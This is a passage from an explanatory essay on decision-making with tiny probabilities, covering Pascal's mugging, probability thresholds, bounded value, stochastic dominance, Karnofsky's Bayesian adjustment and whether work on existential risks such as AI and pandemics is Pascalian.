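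Dividing up a risk in the same way can even lead someone to ignore a certain outcome. Suppose that someone is sure to die tomorrow, with every moment equally likely. A day contains about 8.6 × 10^15 intervals of ten trillionths of a second. The chance of dying in any particular interval is about 1.2 in 10^16, which is below Monton's threshold, so a person who considered each interval separately could ignore her own death. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that this is a general problem, and that a threshold either allows people to ignore things as serious as a sure death or requires more information and calculation than ordinary people can manage.

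A defender might lower the threshold whenever someone divides the outcomes more finely. Barrington answers with a third commander, who may fire a test missile because its chance of going astray is slightly below the threshold. Suppose he is also entered in a free lottery that gives him one of a thousand different prizes if the test goes well. The threshold must fall for the prizes to count, but at the lower threshold the chance of killing civilians counts too, so adding the lottery makes the test impermissible.

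Grouping the outcomes by how bad they are works better. The second commander would then consider the chance of killing at least 99 people, which is 0.004, and hold his fire. This method, called tail discounting, ignores only the best and worst outcomes, and only as long as their combined probability stays below the threshold. But Cibinel (2023) argues that it must produce either fanatical choices of its own or circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

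Another difficulty is that people who ignore small risks also ignore the differences between them. Suppose a doctor disregards any chance of death below one in 500,000. An ordinary dose of vaccine has one chance in 100 million of killing the patient, and a dose that someone has dyed pink for fun has one chance in a million. Both risks are below the doctor's threshold, so the doctor has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose. The size of the harm is ignored too. If the chance of hitting a pedestrian on the way to work is small enough to ignore, a driver has no reason to avoid a car rigged to set off the world's nuclear weapons if it hits someone.

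Using ordinary expected value to break ties would lead the doctor to choose the safer dose and the driver to leave the rigged car at home, but only when the options are exactly tied. If the pink dose were a penny cheaper, the doctor would go back to choosing it.

### Smith's test of abnormality

The philosopher Martin Smith would let people ignore some risks based on how abnormal the outcome would be given their evidence, rather than how improbable it is. An outcome is abnormal in this sense if it would need a special explanation. A driver who goes out to buy painkillers for a friend can ignore the chance of killing someone, because a fatal crash would need an explanation such as failed brakes or a sudden faint. But she may not get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket means death, even if the lottery has so many tickets that it is safer than the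 drive. Some ticket has to come up, so no special explanation would be needed if it were the fatal one.

This test largely avoids the problem of division. Smith ranks possibilities by how abnormal they are, and an either-or possibility is only as abnormal as its least abnormal part. So a risk that people must take seriously cannot consist entirely of parts they may ignore. Barrington's first two commanders would get the same answer, because a missile would have to malfunction to hit any of the buildings.

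Smith's test resembles the demand for a known mechanism, since both require us to consider how an outcome could come about before we consider how bad it would be. If the mugger did have magical powers, the explanation would have to overturn most of what Pascal knows about the world. A catastrophe without a known mechanism would also need an explanation that nobody can yet give. New evidence can bring an ignored danger back into consideration, much as retreating glaciers did for Shue. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* gives the example of Lyme disease, which ticks carry. A traveller who feels well may ignore the chance that she has it, but if she finds a tick bite, her having the disease would need less explanation, and she may have to consider it.

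The resemblance is only partial, because people know how brakes fail and may still ignore the possibility. Nordmann's requirement that a plausible scenario should not greatly surprise people comes closer to Smith's test. For Smith, statistics alone do not make an outcome abnormal. Builders who know only that their materials usually give off little radon, a radioactive gas, cannot ignore the chance of a high level, but they can once inspectors have tested the materials and found them safe. By the same reasoning, people who know only that large asteroids rarely strike should not ignore the danger, though a thorough telescope survey could permit them to.

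Smith's critics object that people should never ignore the most extreme risks. He replies with the example of a shopper choosing between two supermarkets. The route to one passes diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance that the shopper will hit an envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and start a nuclear war. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore this risk and compare prices. That seems right, but the case is easy because the story is so contrived. It gives less support for ignoring a catastrophe that serious people have studied, even if they still think it would need an unusual explanation.

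Abnormal risks can also add up. Suppose a power station has 10,000 parts, each with an independent one-in-20,000 chance of failing and causing an accident. The chance of an accident is about 39 per cent, yet each failure would need its own explanation, so an operator could apparently ignore them all. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) responds to critics who say that risks add up, arguing that a different interpretation of his theory avoids their criticisms "to an extent". The operator could also use ordinary expected value, since Smith allows people to choose by either method. This makes his theory safer but less helpful, because it also allows Pascal to hand over his wallet.

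### Paying for nothing

Using a probability threshold can lead people into sure losses. Suppose a woman ignores any probability below one in 1,000. There is a one in four chance that someone will offer her a choice tomorrow between £100 and a ticket with one chance in 500 of winning £1 million. If the offer comes, she will take the ticket, which has an expected value of £2,000. But today her chance of getting the ticket and winning is one in 2,000, so she regards a plan to take it as worthless. A plan to take the £100 is worth £25 to her. She will therefore pay £10 today to anyone who can bind her to take the £100 tomorrow. Whatever happens, she ends up £10 poorer than if she had paid nothing and taken the £100 when it was offered.

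Schemes like this are called money pumps. In the simplest kind, a person whose preferences form a circle trades one thing for another until she pays to get back what she had at the start (Gustafsson 2022). Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that people who treat small probabilities as zero can be exploited because they violate two axioms of expected utility theory. One is Independence, which Wilkinson's repair of expected value also drops. The other is Continuity, which roughly means that a slight enough change in the probabilities should not reverse a clear preference. She concludes that the money pump that exploits violations of Independence makes such discounting less plausible.

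The woman could avoid the loss by deciding today to take the £100 and sticking to her plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson argues against it. A defender of Monton could also say that nobody will run such a scheme at his threshold. A ticket with one chance in a quadrillion would have to offer more than £100 quadrillion to be worth more than £100, and no seller could pay that. This is a fair answer to the worry about losing money, but the woman's judgements today and tomorrow still conflict, as the money pump was meant to show.

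Fanatics are also vulnerable to money pumps, since they would exchange any prize from the St Petersburg game for a new ticket. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen imagines a fanatic who holds a ticket for a slightly improved version of the game. She knows that once she sees her prize, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a ticket to the ordinary game. She therefore pays $50 beforehand to prevent the exchange, though she could have kept her prize for nothing. This case depends on an infinite expected value, and philosophers disagree about whether it shows anything about finite choices. Still, a fanatic who uses money pumps to attack thresholds has to explain why they don't count against fanaticism too.

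### A ceiling on value

People who limit how much value an outcome can have need not ignore any probability or give up Independence. Kosonen notes that the standard derivations of expected utility theory typically require such a limit anyway. One simple way to build in a ceiling C is to say that n happy days are worth

C × n / (n + C).

The first few days are worth almost exactly one unit each. Later days are worth less and less, and no number of days is worth as much as C.

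If Pascal's ceiling on value is a million days, the mugger's 1,000 quadrillion days are worth just under a million. Multiplying that by the probability of one in 10 quadrillion gives about a ten-billionth of a day, so Pascal keeps his wallet. This works only if the ceiling is low enough. With a ceiling of 10^20 days, he would value the offer at about 99 days and hand the wallet over.

A ceiling has a similar effect on Bostrom's calculation. If no number of future lives can be worth more than a trillion lives at their full value, then 10^52 lives are worth hardly more than 10^16. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 is then worth about a hundred-millionth of a life, compared with 10^30 lives on Bostrom's assumptions. But reducing it by one part in 1,000 is still worth about a billion lives, so the case for larger reductions remains strong.

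The strangest results come when the world's value is already close to the limit. Suppose the universe contains 999 trillion happy lives and the ceiling on total value is equivalent to a trillion lives, each counted at the value it would have in an otherwise empty universe. The universe's value is 99.9 per cent of the maximum, and one more happy life adds only a millionth of what it would add to an empty universe. A person who accepts this ceiling would refuse a gamble with a 99.8 per cent chance of multiplying the number of lives by a billion and a 0.2 per cent chance of losing them all. This looks like a refusal to risk ruin, but it follows from expected value, because the gamble is worth less than 99.8 per cent of the maximum and the universe is already at 99.9 per cent.

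If there is also a limit on how bad things can be, she would gamble recklessly near it. Suppose the universe contains so much misery that it is 99.9 per cent of the way to that limit. She would then accept a 99.8 per cent chance of making the misery a billion times worse for a 0.2 per cent chance of ending it. Many people would find that harder to accept than paying the mugger. A defender can reply that the real world is far from either limit, but as Beckstead and Thomas point out, she would have to know how much happiness and misery there is in distant galaxies to be sure. She would also need a reason for setting the upper limit at a trillion lives, a figure that seems as arbitrary as Monton's threshold.

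### Stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to avoid choosing any such number by proposing that people should reject an option only if another stochastically dominates it. In Kosonen's example, option A has an even chance of saving one life or three, and option B has an even chance of saving one or two. Both are certain to save at least one life and have the same chance of saving at least two, but only A can save three. A therefore dominates B, so nobody should choose B.

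This principle alone settles very little. Suppose someone must choose between saving one life for certain and a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. The sure option is more likely to save at least one life, and the gamble is more likely to save at least two, so neither dominates. The gamble has ten times the expected value, but a person who rejected only dominated options could choose either.

Tarsney found that uncertainty about the rest of the world changes this. Suppose a person cares about the total number of good lives in the universe and has only a vague idea of what it is. For any total T, the sure life brings the universe up to T only if the rest of the universe falls exactly one life short. The gamble does so if it pays off and the shortfall is anywhere from one life to 1,000. If all those shortfalls are about equally probable, the gamble is about 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 times as likely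 to make the difference. When this is true for every T, the gamble dominates, and she has to take it.

A gamble with one chance in 10^20 of paying off cannot raise the probability of reaching any total by more than one in 10^20, however large the prize. Unless the person's uncertainty is spread across at least 10^20 totals, saving one life for sure raises the probability of reaching at least one of them by more than that. The gamble therefore does not dominate, and she may turn it down.

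The change from moderate to tiny probabilities is gradual. Suppose the chance that her best guess is wrong by more than d billion lives is e^(−d), which is 37 per cent for one billion and 5 per cent for three billion, with errors equally likely in either direction. A gamble that might save V lives then dominates saving one life for certain if its probability is at least

(1 − e^(−1/b)) / (1 − e^(−V/b)),

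where b is one billion.

| Lives the gamble might save | Expected value favours it above | Dominance requires it from about |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 630 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion |
| 10^52 | 1 in 10^52 | 1 in a billion |

Dominance ranks ordinary gambles as expected value does, but it never requires taking a gamble with odds much worse than one in a billion. Nobody has to choose this limit as they would a threshold, because it comes from the person's own uncertainty. Someone who follows dominance still treats improbable outcomes as possible, so she would prefer the safer of two vaccines.

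The limit depends on her uncertainty. With a spread of 10^20 lives instead of a billion, she would have to take gambles with odds of about one in 10^20, the size of the reduction in Bostrom's calculation. Kosonen therefore warns that dominance can still require fanatical choices, and Wilkinson used much the same reasoning to defend fanaticism. If her uncertainty disappeared, she would be free to save one life for certain rather than take a 99 per cent chance of saving 1,000. It is odd that learning how many people live in other galaxies would release her from a duty to people here. Tarsney defends this consequence, and argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the world can hardly avoid being uncertain about it.

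Pascal is thinking only of his own happiness, so his uncertainty about how many happy days he will have might span only tens of thousands. That range is too narrow for dominance to require him to give up his wallet for a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Dominance still permits him to give it up, because keeping it gives him no chance of that many happy days.

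## The case for distrusting the estimate and keeping the rule

Thresholds, ceilings and dominance all change the decision rule. Pascal could instead keep choosing by expected value and question his probability estimate. He told the mugger that his credence was one in 10 quadrillion, but he had no evidence favouring that figure over one in 10 quintillion. At the lower figure, the offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days has an expected value of a tenth of a happy day, so Pascal would keep his wallet.

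### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this approach in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who rank charities by rough estimates of how much good they do and ignore how reliable the estimates are. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that spending the $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. If they went by the estimates alone, they would let the child drown.

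Karnofsky found a better method on BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. At the time, the site scored every beer as though it had started with ten average reviews of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars scores 4.70. The three five-star reviews raise the first beer's score above the average, but not above the second beer's score.

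This kind of correction matters most when someone picks the highest of many estimates. Suppose 100 charities all achieve nothing, and the estimate for each is wrong by a random amount, typically about one unit in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, so a donor who chooses that charity will be disappointed, even though none of the estimates is biased. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) explains this effect. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) lists Karnofsky's adjustment among the proposed solutions, although Karnofsky had not directly mentioned the curse.

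To apply the idea to charities, Karnofsky used a prior, which describes what someone expects before seeing the estimate. He supposed that the values of a person's possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of zero, and that the errors in the estimate follow another bell curve. The spread of each curve is its standard deviation, and the variance is the square of that. The corrected value is then

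estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance).

Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of actions have a value between −1 and 1. Someone now estimates that a particular action has a value of 100. What the estimate is worth depends on its error:

| Standard deviation of the error | Corrected value of an estimate of 100 |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.01 |
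| 10 | about 1 |
| 5 | about 3.8 |
| 1 | 50 |

If the mugger claims that paying him has a value of X, the claim is so rough that its error is also X, and the corrected value is X / (X² + 1). Once X is above 1, a larger promise makes the offer worth less. Karnofsky thinks this is right, because a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm 100, and far more believable than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

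Karnofsky contrasts his formula with a correction that only looks cautious. A donor might assume a 99.99 per cent chance that an estimate is completely wrong, but still multiply the remaining 0.01 per cent by the promised value. For a claim of a million units, this leaves an expected value of 100. Karnofsky's formula leaves about a millionth of a unit when the estimate's error is as large as the claim.

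The philosopher Toby Ord commented that Karnofsky had conflated whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it, and that only the calculation was at fault. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, went further. He thought that expected value may be the right goal, but that calculating it explicitly is usually a poor way to reach it. He compared such calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. Karnofsky did not recommend calculating the adjustment with a formula in most cases, because people can rarely put numbers on their prior or their error.

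### What a known mechanism adds

The formula shows why someone who maximises expected value should care about mechanisms. Suppose two people each estimate the value of a precaution at 100. The first cannot say how the disaster would happen, so the error in her estimate is about 100 and its corrected value is 0.01. The second can trace the steps that lead to the disaster and has measurements for most of them, so his error is 5 and his corrected value is 3.8, nearly 400 times hers.

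Shue used an understood mechanism in place of a probability that nobody could calculate. Here, understanding the mechanism instead makes the calculation more reliable. It can also count against a precaution, because it may show that the harm would be small.

Other evidence can reduce the error too. Karnofsky gives more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated lines of analysis support it. If each rough guess has an independent error of 100, averaging 400 of them reduces the error to 5, the same as the single estimate based on a mechanism. But 400 people guessing about an unfamiliar danger will probably share many mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

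*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), a detailed reply to Karnofsky, adds that repeated checks on one step in a process have limited value while the other steps remain uncertain. Ten studies of how fast a disease spreads would provide little evidence about whether it could kill everyone. The reply also warns against correcting an estimate twice. If the person who made the estimate has already lowered it because it looked too good to be true, a donor who lowers it again for the same reason will get a figure that is too low.

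### Priors with fat tails

The reply's main objection is to the bell-curve prior. In Karnofsky's example, this prior all but rules out a value of 100 before anyone looks at the evidence. Its probability density is about 10^22 times lower at 10 than at zero, and more than 10^2,171 times lower at 100.

Some real differences between charities are too large for such a prior. The reply quotes Carl Shulman's point that vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich countries. On a bell curve, fewer than one charity in 10,000 would be more than four standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one in 100 billion more than seven.

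Shulman also showed that the prior has an absurd implication. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, then some efforts to protect it, such as tracking asteroids, do an immense amount of good for their cost. But the prior makes it almost certain that no charity does that much good. So anyone who accepts the prior must conclude from an assumption about charities that humanity almost certainly has no long future.

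The corrected value is much higher if a fat-tailed prior replaces the bell curve. The curve from Wilkinson's Agnesi game puts half of all values between −1 and 1, but its tails thin out slowly. Under this prior, an estimate of 100 with an error of 5 has a corrected value of about 99.5, compared with 3.8 under the bell curve. With an error of 100, the corrected value is about 0.95, compared with 0.01. If the estimate and its error grow together from there, the corrected value stays close to 0.95 instead of falling towards zero, as it does under the bell curve.

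Karnofsky accepted that his model was a simplification. He thought the crucial question was whether the probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. On the Agnesi curve, the two change at the same rate, so the value of the mugger's offer levels off. If the probability falls faster, larger unsupported claims are eventually worth less, as Karnofsky wanted. If it falls more slowly, their value keeps growing, and a large enough promise can again justify paying the mugger.

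Nobody knows which kind of prior is right for attempts to change the distant future. Karnofsky relied on his experience of how much his actions achieve, but nobody has experience of effects that last for thousands of years. Distributions with very fat tails are also a problem. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) later used medians because such distributions produced unrealistically high means, but a median is not an expected value.

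A prior can also be sceptical and still be overcome by evidence. In one of the reply's examples, the best international aid saves 1,000 lives per million dollars, work on existential risk is claimed to save 100,000, and the prior chance of finding a charity that good is one in a million. But most of those million charities would be obviously unsuitable, so a donor could rule them out quickly. People overcome longer odds whenever they recognise an acquaintance in a foreign country, since the chance that a given passer-by is that person may be one in billions before they see her face.

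Karnofsky agreed that his adjustment defeats the case for a charity working on existential risk only if the charity relies on the size of the stakes and offers no strong argument that it can make a difference. He also said that his prior applied to how much better one action is than another, not directly to the number of lives saved. A donor who compares a 10^-10 chance of saving 10^30 lives with an even chance of saving one life may be right about the value of the first and still underestimate the second, since helping one person can have effects far into the future.

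### A penalty on vast influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more specific reason to doubt the mugger. If one person's decision settles the fate of N people, someone picked at random from everyone involved has only about one chance in N of being the person who decides. So the more people Pascal could supposedly save, the less likely he is to be in a position to save them.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, calls this a leverage penalty. It addresses a problem he had found in Solomonoff induction, where adding an up-arrow to the number of victims barely lowers the story's probability. Under Hanson's penalty, the probability falls as fast as the number rises, so an offer to save N people has an expected value of about one life, whatever N is.

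Saving one expected life for five dollars is still a bargain. If the possibilities of saving N people, N + 1 people, N + 2 people and so on each add about one expected life, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses, which should make the total finite.

The penalty applies most naturally to offers that affect many people. Bostrom's mugger offers happy days to Pascal alone, so Pascal's choice does not decide anyone else's fate. A defender might count days instead of people, and argue that few days in any life can determine how 1,000 quadrillion other days will go. That extension seems reasonable, but it needs a separate argument.

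### Evidence that could overcome the penalty

Yudkowsky worried that a person who applied the penalty strictly could never learn that she was wrong. He imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol, where a googol is 10^100. When the victim refuses, the mugger tears a hole in the sky, and people in the next street scream. She still refuses, because she would need about a googol bits of evidence to overcome the penalty, where each bit doubles the odds, and no human brain could take in that many.

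She has the same problem at work when a colleague discovers simple equations that fit all the observations of dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. If the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, whose existence would depend on what people on Earth do now. The penalty makes influence over so many people almost impossible, so she has to reject the equations, however well they fit.

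Yudkowsky calculated that the penalty has no such effect on more ordinary claims about humanity's future. He supposed that the reachable universe could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. The prior probability of being one of those people is then about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and anyone who looks around and sees the Earth has far more. The penalty therefore gives no reason to dismiss efforts to prevent extinction, though Yudkowsky concedes that the calculation becomes more complicated if many people are living in simulations of the past.

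He considered a less stubborn response to the mugger. Suppose the victim puts the chance that the mugger can save 3^^^3 people at one in 3^^^3, and then the sky opens. If that sight is a billion times more likely when the mugger is telling the truth, she multiplies her probability by a billion. The probability is still absurdly small, but the expected value of paying him is now a billion lives, so she hands over the five dollars. She would do the same if he had promised to save far more people, because only the strength of his evidence matters.

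This is close to what people who ask for a mechanism want, because a mugger can't succeed just by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky was still uneasy about someone who pays while insisting that the mugger is almost certainly lying. He said that if he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original probability had been a mistake, because a person whose probabilities are reliable should practically never see strong evidence for something she has rated at 10^-100. But he would revise the number only if he saw the evidence, so he would not pay a mugger who asked him to imagine the sky opening and work backwards to a higher probability.

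I think he is right about how a sensible person would react, but that reaction is not a rule, because it leaves open how small a probability must be before surprising evidence should make someone discard it instead of updating it. Yudkowsky admitted that this part was underspecified and the whole problem still open. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, which defends building scepticism about huge payoffs into the prior, concedes that this does not eliminate fanaticism. If the probabilities do not fall fast enough as the payoffs grow, some long shots will still be worth taking, and evidence can make others so.

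### Planning for one's own mistakes

In Russell's sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal has lost his wallet and expects to meet more muggers. His friend Arnauld asks him to decide in advance how he will respond to the next one, allowing for the mistakes he is likely to make in a dark alley. Arnauld does not ask him to give up expected value.

In a simple case, half the muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a 10^-20 chance. Pascal can tell the two groups apart no better than by tossing a coin, so whatever he decides, the average chance that the mugger is honest is about 5 × 10^-17. The mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and offers just enough happy days to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile, with an expected return of 1.5 days for a wallet worth one.

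If Pascal's estimate is 10^-16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days. At the average chance of honesty, that is worth only 0.75 days, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If his estimate is 10^-20, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10^20 days, which is worth about 7,500 days, so Pascal should plan to accept. He ends up planning to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest. Pascal finds this bizarre, but it follows because a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

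Russell then gives Pascal some ability to judge muggers. Pascal's middle expectation is that a mugger has a 10^-16 chance of being honest, give or take two orders of magnitude, and his estimates are typically wrong by three orders of magnitude in either direction. Arnauld says Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225, so that he refuses an offer of a hundredfold return but accepts a thousandfold one.

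The set-up does not seem to support that figure. Given an estimate of 10^-12, the median for the true probability is about 600 times lower. But expected value depends on the average, and a few cases in which the mugger is much more honest than he looks dominate the average. Using the standard formula for a bell curve in orders of magnitude, the average is about 2.6 × 10^-12, which is higher than Pascal's estimate. On these numbers, Pascal should accept the hundredfold return.

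The correction strengthens Russell's conclusion. Arnauld concedes that any discount for error will be finite, so a big enough offer can always outweigh it. He hopes the approach will be more useful to people comparing well-understood charities with speculative ones, since nobody is raising the promised benefits to exploit them. They would still need to know what kinds of mistakes they tend to make, because correcting for some mistakes raises the value of a long shot.

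### Robust and non-robust probabilities

Two equally small probabilities can deserve very different treatment. The chance that a fair coin lands heads thirty times in a row is about one in a billion. This estimate is robust, meaning that further evidence is unlikely to change it much. Someone might also guess that a new technology has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying humanity, but a month of research could change that guess by a factor of a million.

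A non-robust probability can be too low. Suppose someone guesses that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that research would raise it to one in 1,000. Then her present probability should be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times her guess. A reassuringly low probability that comes from a calculation can be too low for the same reason, since the calculation may contain a mistake, as some safety arguments in physics have.

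The lack of a robust estimate is a reason to adjust the number up or down, depending on the prior. People disagree about which prior to use, and the philosopher David Thorstad argues for low prior probabilities for speculative claims about the distant future. The lack of a robust estimate is also a reason to fund research before expensive precautions, because research could change the decision, which it could not do for a bet on a coin already known to be fair.

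A robust probability can be tiny and still justify action. If astronomers had good evidence that a new telescope would lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, someone who maximises expected value could multiply that figure by the stakes with some confidence, because it would not depend on anyone's willingness to imagine a disaster.

But the estimates for the devil's tickets are robust as well. The dying woman knows exactly what each ticket offers, so correcting her estimates would not help her. If she keeps the rule and places no limit on the value of more happy years, she has to take the last ticket.

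## The case that the risks in question are not tiny

The devil's last ticket has about a 2 in 10^22 chance of working. Many people who try to prevent human extinction say the probabilities they deal with are far larger, so the puzzles about tiny probabilities have little to do with their work. They compare themselves to a pilot doing safety checks rather than to Pascal handing his wallet to a mugger. Whether they are right depends on which probability they mean.

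### Three probabilities

Someone deciding whether to help prevent a catastrophe might consider any of these:

- The risk: how likely the catastrophe is without further efforts to prevent it.
- The effect of a joint effort: how likely it is that many people's work, taken together, averts the catastrophe.
- The effect of one contribution: how likely it is that one person's gift or career makes the difference.

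People who refuse to risk ruin mainly ask whether the risk exceeds their limit, whereas people who maximise expected value need to know the effect of what they are choosing. A government may be choosing a whole programme, while a donor is choosing a single gift.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, give figures that show how far apart the three can be. They put the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence at no less than one in 1,000 over the coming century, counting only outcomes at least as bad as extinction. They also estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1 per cent of those catastrophes. The billion dollars would then have a chance of

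1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

of averting one. A gift of $1,000 is a millionth of the total, so its share of the effect is one in 10^11, or one in 100 billion.

The same calculation works for the other dangers they discuss:

| Danger | Risk over a century | Joint effort | Chance that the effort averts it | Chance that $1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
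| Pandemics | 1 in 22,000 | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 550 trillion |
| Asteroids over 10 km wide | 1 in 15 billion | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 360 quadrillion |

The last column assumes that every dollar has the same effect. But a charity might need $100,000 to hire one more researcher, in which case the first 99 gifts of $1,000 would change nothing and the hundredth would make the hire possible. A donor who does not know how close the charity is to its target still has the same average effect. Greaves and MacAskill think early gifts probably do more than later ones, because sensible donors pay for the best work first.

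On these figures, it is therefore reasonable to claim that the risks from artificial intelligence and pandemics are not tiny. The risk from large asteroids is tiny, and so is the chance that a $1,000 gift would prevent extinction from any of the three. For asteroids, that chance is even lower than the chance Pascal gave Bostrom's mugger of keeping his promise.

The largest figures in the table have the weakest support. Astronomers can count asteroids, but the pandemic figure is an average of widely differing estimates, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the effects of work on AI safety.

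### Precautions against one-in-a-million risks

In *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues that people are wrong to worry that they are falling for Pascal's wager just because they put the risk they work on at one in 1,000. A lower risk makes the work proportionally less valuable, but is no reason to dismiss it altogether. He suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is one in a million or more, because people routinely guard against risks of that size and are considered prudent for doing so.

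Lewis's main example is flying. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and fewer than one flight in a million has an engine failure that leads to a fatal crash. Airlines still fit more than one engine, and pilots practise engine failures in simulators and plan before each take-off what they would do if an engine stopped. Each of these precautions lowers the chance of a fatal crash by less than one in a million, since a pilot who skipped the planning, for example, would probably cope anyway. Lewis makes the same point about building inspectors, whose careful work only slightly lowers an already remote chance of collapse.

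He does not claim that every such precaution is worth its cost. Perhaps airlines spend too much on safety. If they do, it is because the expected benefits are too small to justify the expense, and showing this requires multiplying the benefits by their probabilities.

One reader replied that Lewis's examples come with good statistics, whereas a person considering a year of AI safety research has to guess. If she multiplies five quantities and each may be wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be wrong by a factor of 100,000. Lewis prefers to lower the estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then take the lower figure at face value. That is close to Karnofsky's advice, and it means the one-in-a-million comparison applies only if the probability is still that high after the correction.

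### Voting and campaigning

Elections are a closer comparison, since a voter joins a large effort and almost certainly does not decide the result. Lewis cites early work that put the chance of casting the decisive vote at between one and ten divided by the number of voters. In an election with 100 million voters, it could be as low as one in 100 million. But if the better party would make each of 300 million people $1,000 better off, the expected benefit of a vote is

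1/100 million × 300 million × $1,000 = $3,000.

In a larger electorate, a single vote is less likely to be decisive, but the result usually affects more people, so the expected benefit of voting stays about the same.

Robert Wiblin, who writes about how to do good effectively, compares work on existential risk to election campaigning. In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, he puts the chance that a volunteer swings an American presidential election at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. People may call campaigning a waste of time because the candidates are too alike or the odds too long, but he has never heard anyone object to it merely because it combines a small chance with a large payoff. He guesses that a talented person who spent a whole career trying to avert a global catastrophe would be ten to a hundred times less likely to succeed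 than the volunteer. Their chance would be between one in a million and one in a billion, with far more at stake than in any election.

Wiblin sees no point between the volunteer and the career at which expected value should stop applying. He adds that a probability threshold could have the odd result that one person should avoid a project but a group of 100 should take it on together.

The comparison with voting is a reply to anyone who rejects all long shots on principle. It gives less support to the claim that work on existential risk is worthwhile, because voters together are certain to decide an election. Nobody knows whether any amount of work would prevent a particular catastrophe.

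### Whether the whole effort is a long shot

Yudkowsky came to regret the term "Pascal's mugging" because people applied it to any proposal with high stakes. He refuses to justify work on existential risk by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. He sees nothing Pascalian in a contribution that raises a large effort's chance of success very slightly, because any large effort that must either succeed or fail consists of such contributions. He thinks the reasoning becomes Pascalian only when the whole route to a good outcome is improbable and someone uses the size of the payoff to end the discussion.

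The reason for this distinction is easier to see when many people contribute. If a million donors each give $1,000 to AI safety, they raise $1 billion, which on Greaves and MacAskill's figures gives them a combined one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. If a million people each hand a wallet to the same mugger, the chance that he will keep his promise is still one in 10 quadrillion, because the extra wallets don't make him any more able to keep it.

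Yudkowsky also expects that anyone whose work has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's future can find other work with a better chance. That may not be true for some dangers. On the figures above, the entire search for the remaining large asteroids has one chance in 300 billion of preventing extinction, so it fails his test. Supporters could still argue that the search is worthwhile because an impact might kill millions of people without causing extinction.

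His test also leaves open how improbable a route must be before it counts as Pascalian. Two people might agree that humanity has one chance in 1,000 of surviving advanced AI, but one might call the whole effort a long shot while the other might think those odds well worth working to improve.

### Seat belts and the total risk

Greaves and MacAskill defend their argument by comparing it to everyday precautions. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They argue that it isn't fanatical for a society to spend $1 billion on AI safety either, because the money has a better than one-in-a-million chance of making a difference.

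*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on Greaves and MacAskill's argument, makes two objections. The simpler one is that a driver who puts on a seat belt gives up only a few seconds, so the example does not show that a large sacrifice would be reasonable at the same odds. By contrast, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that bednets save 0.025 lives for every $100, so a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety instead gives up about 250,000 lives that it could have saved with near certainty.

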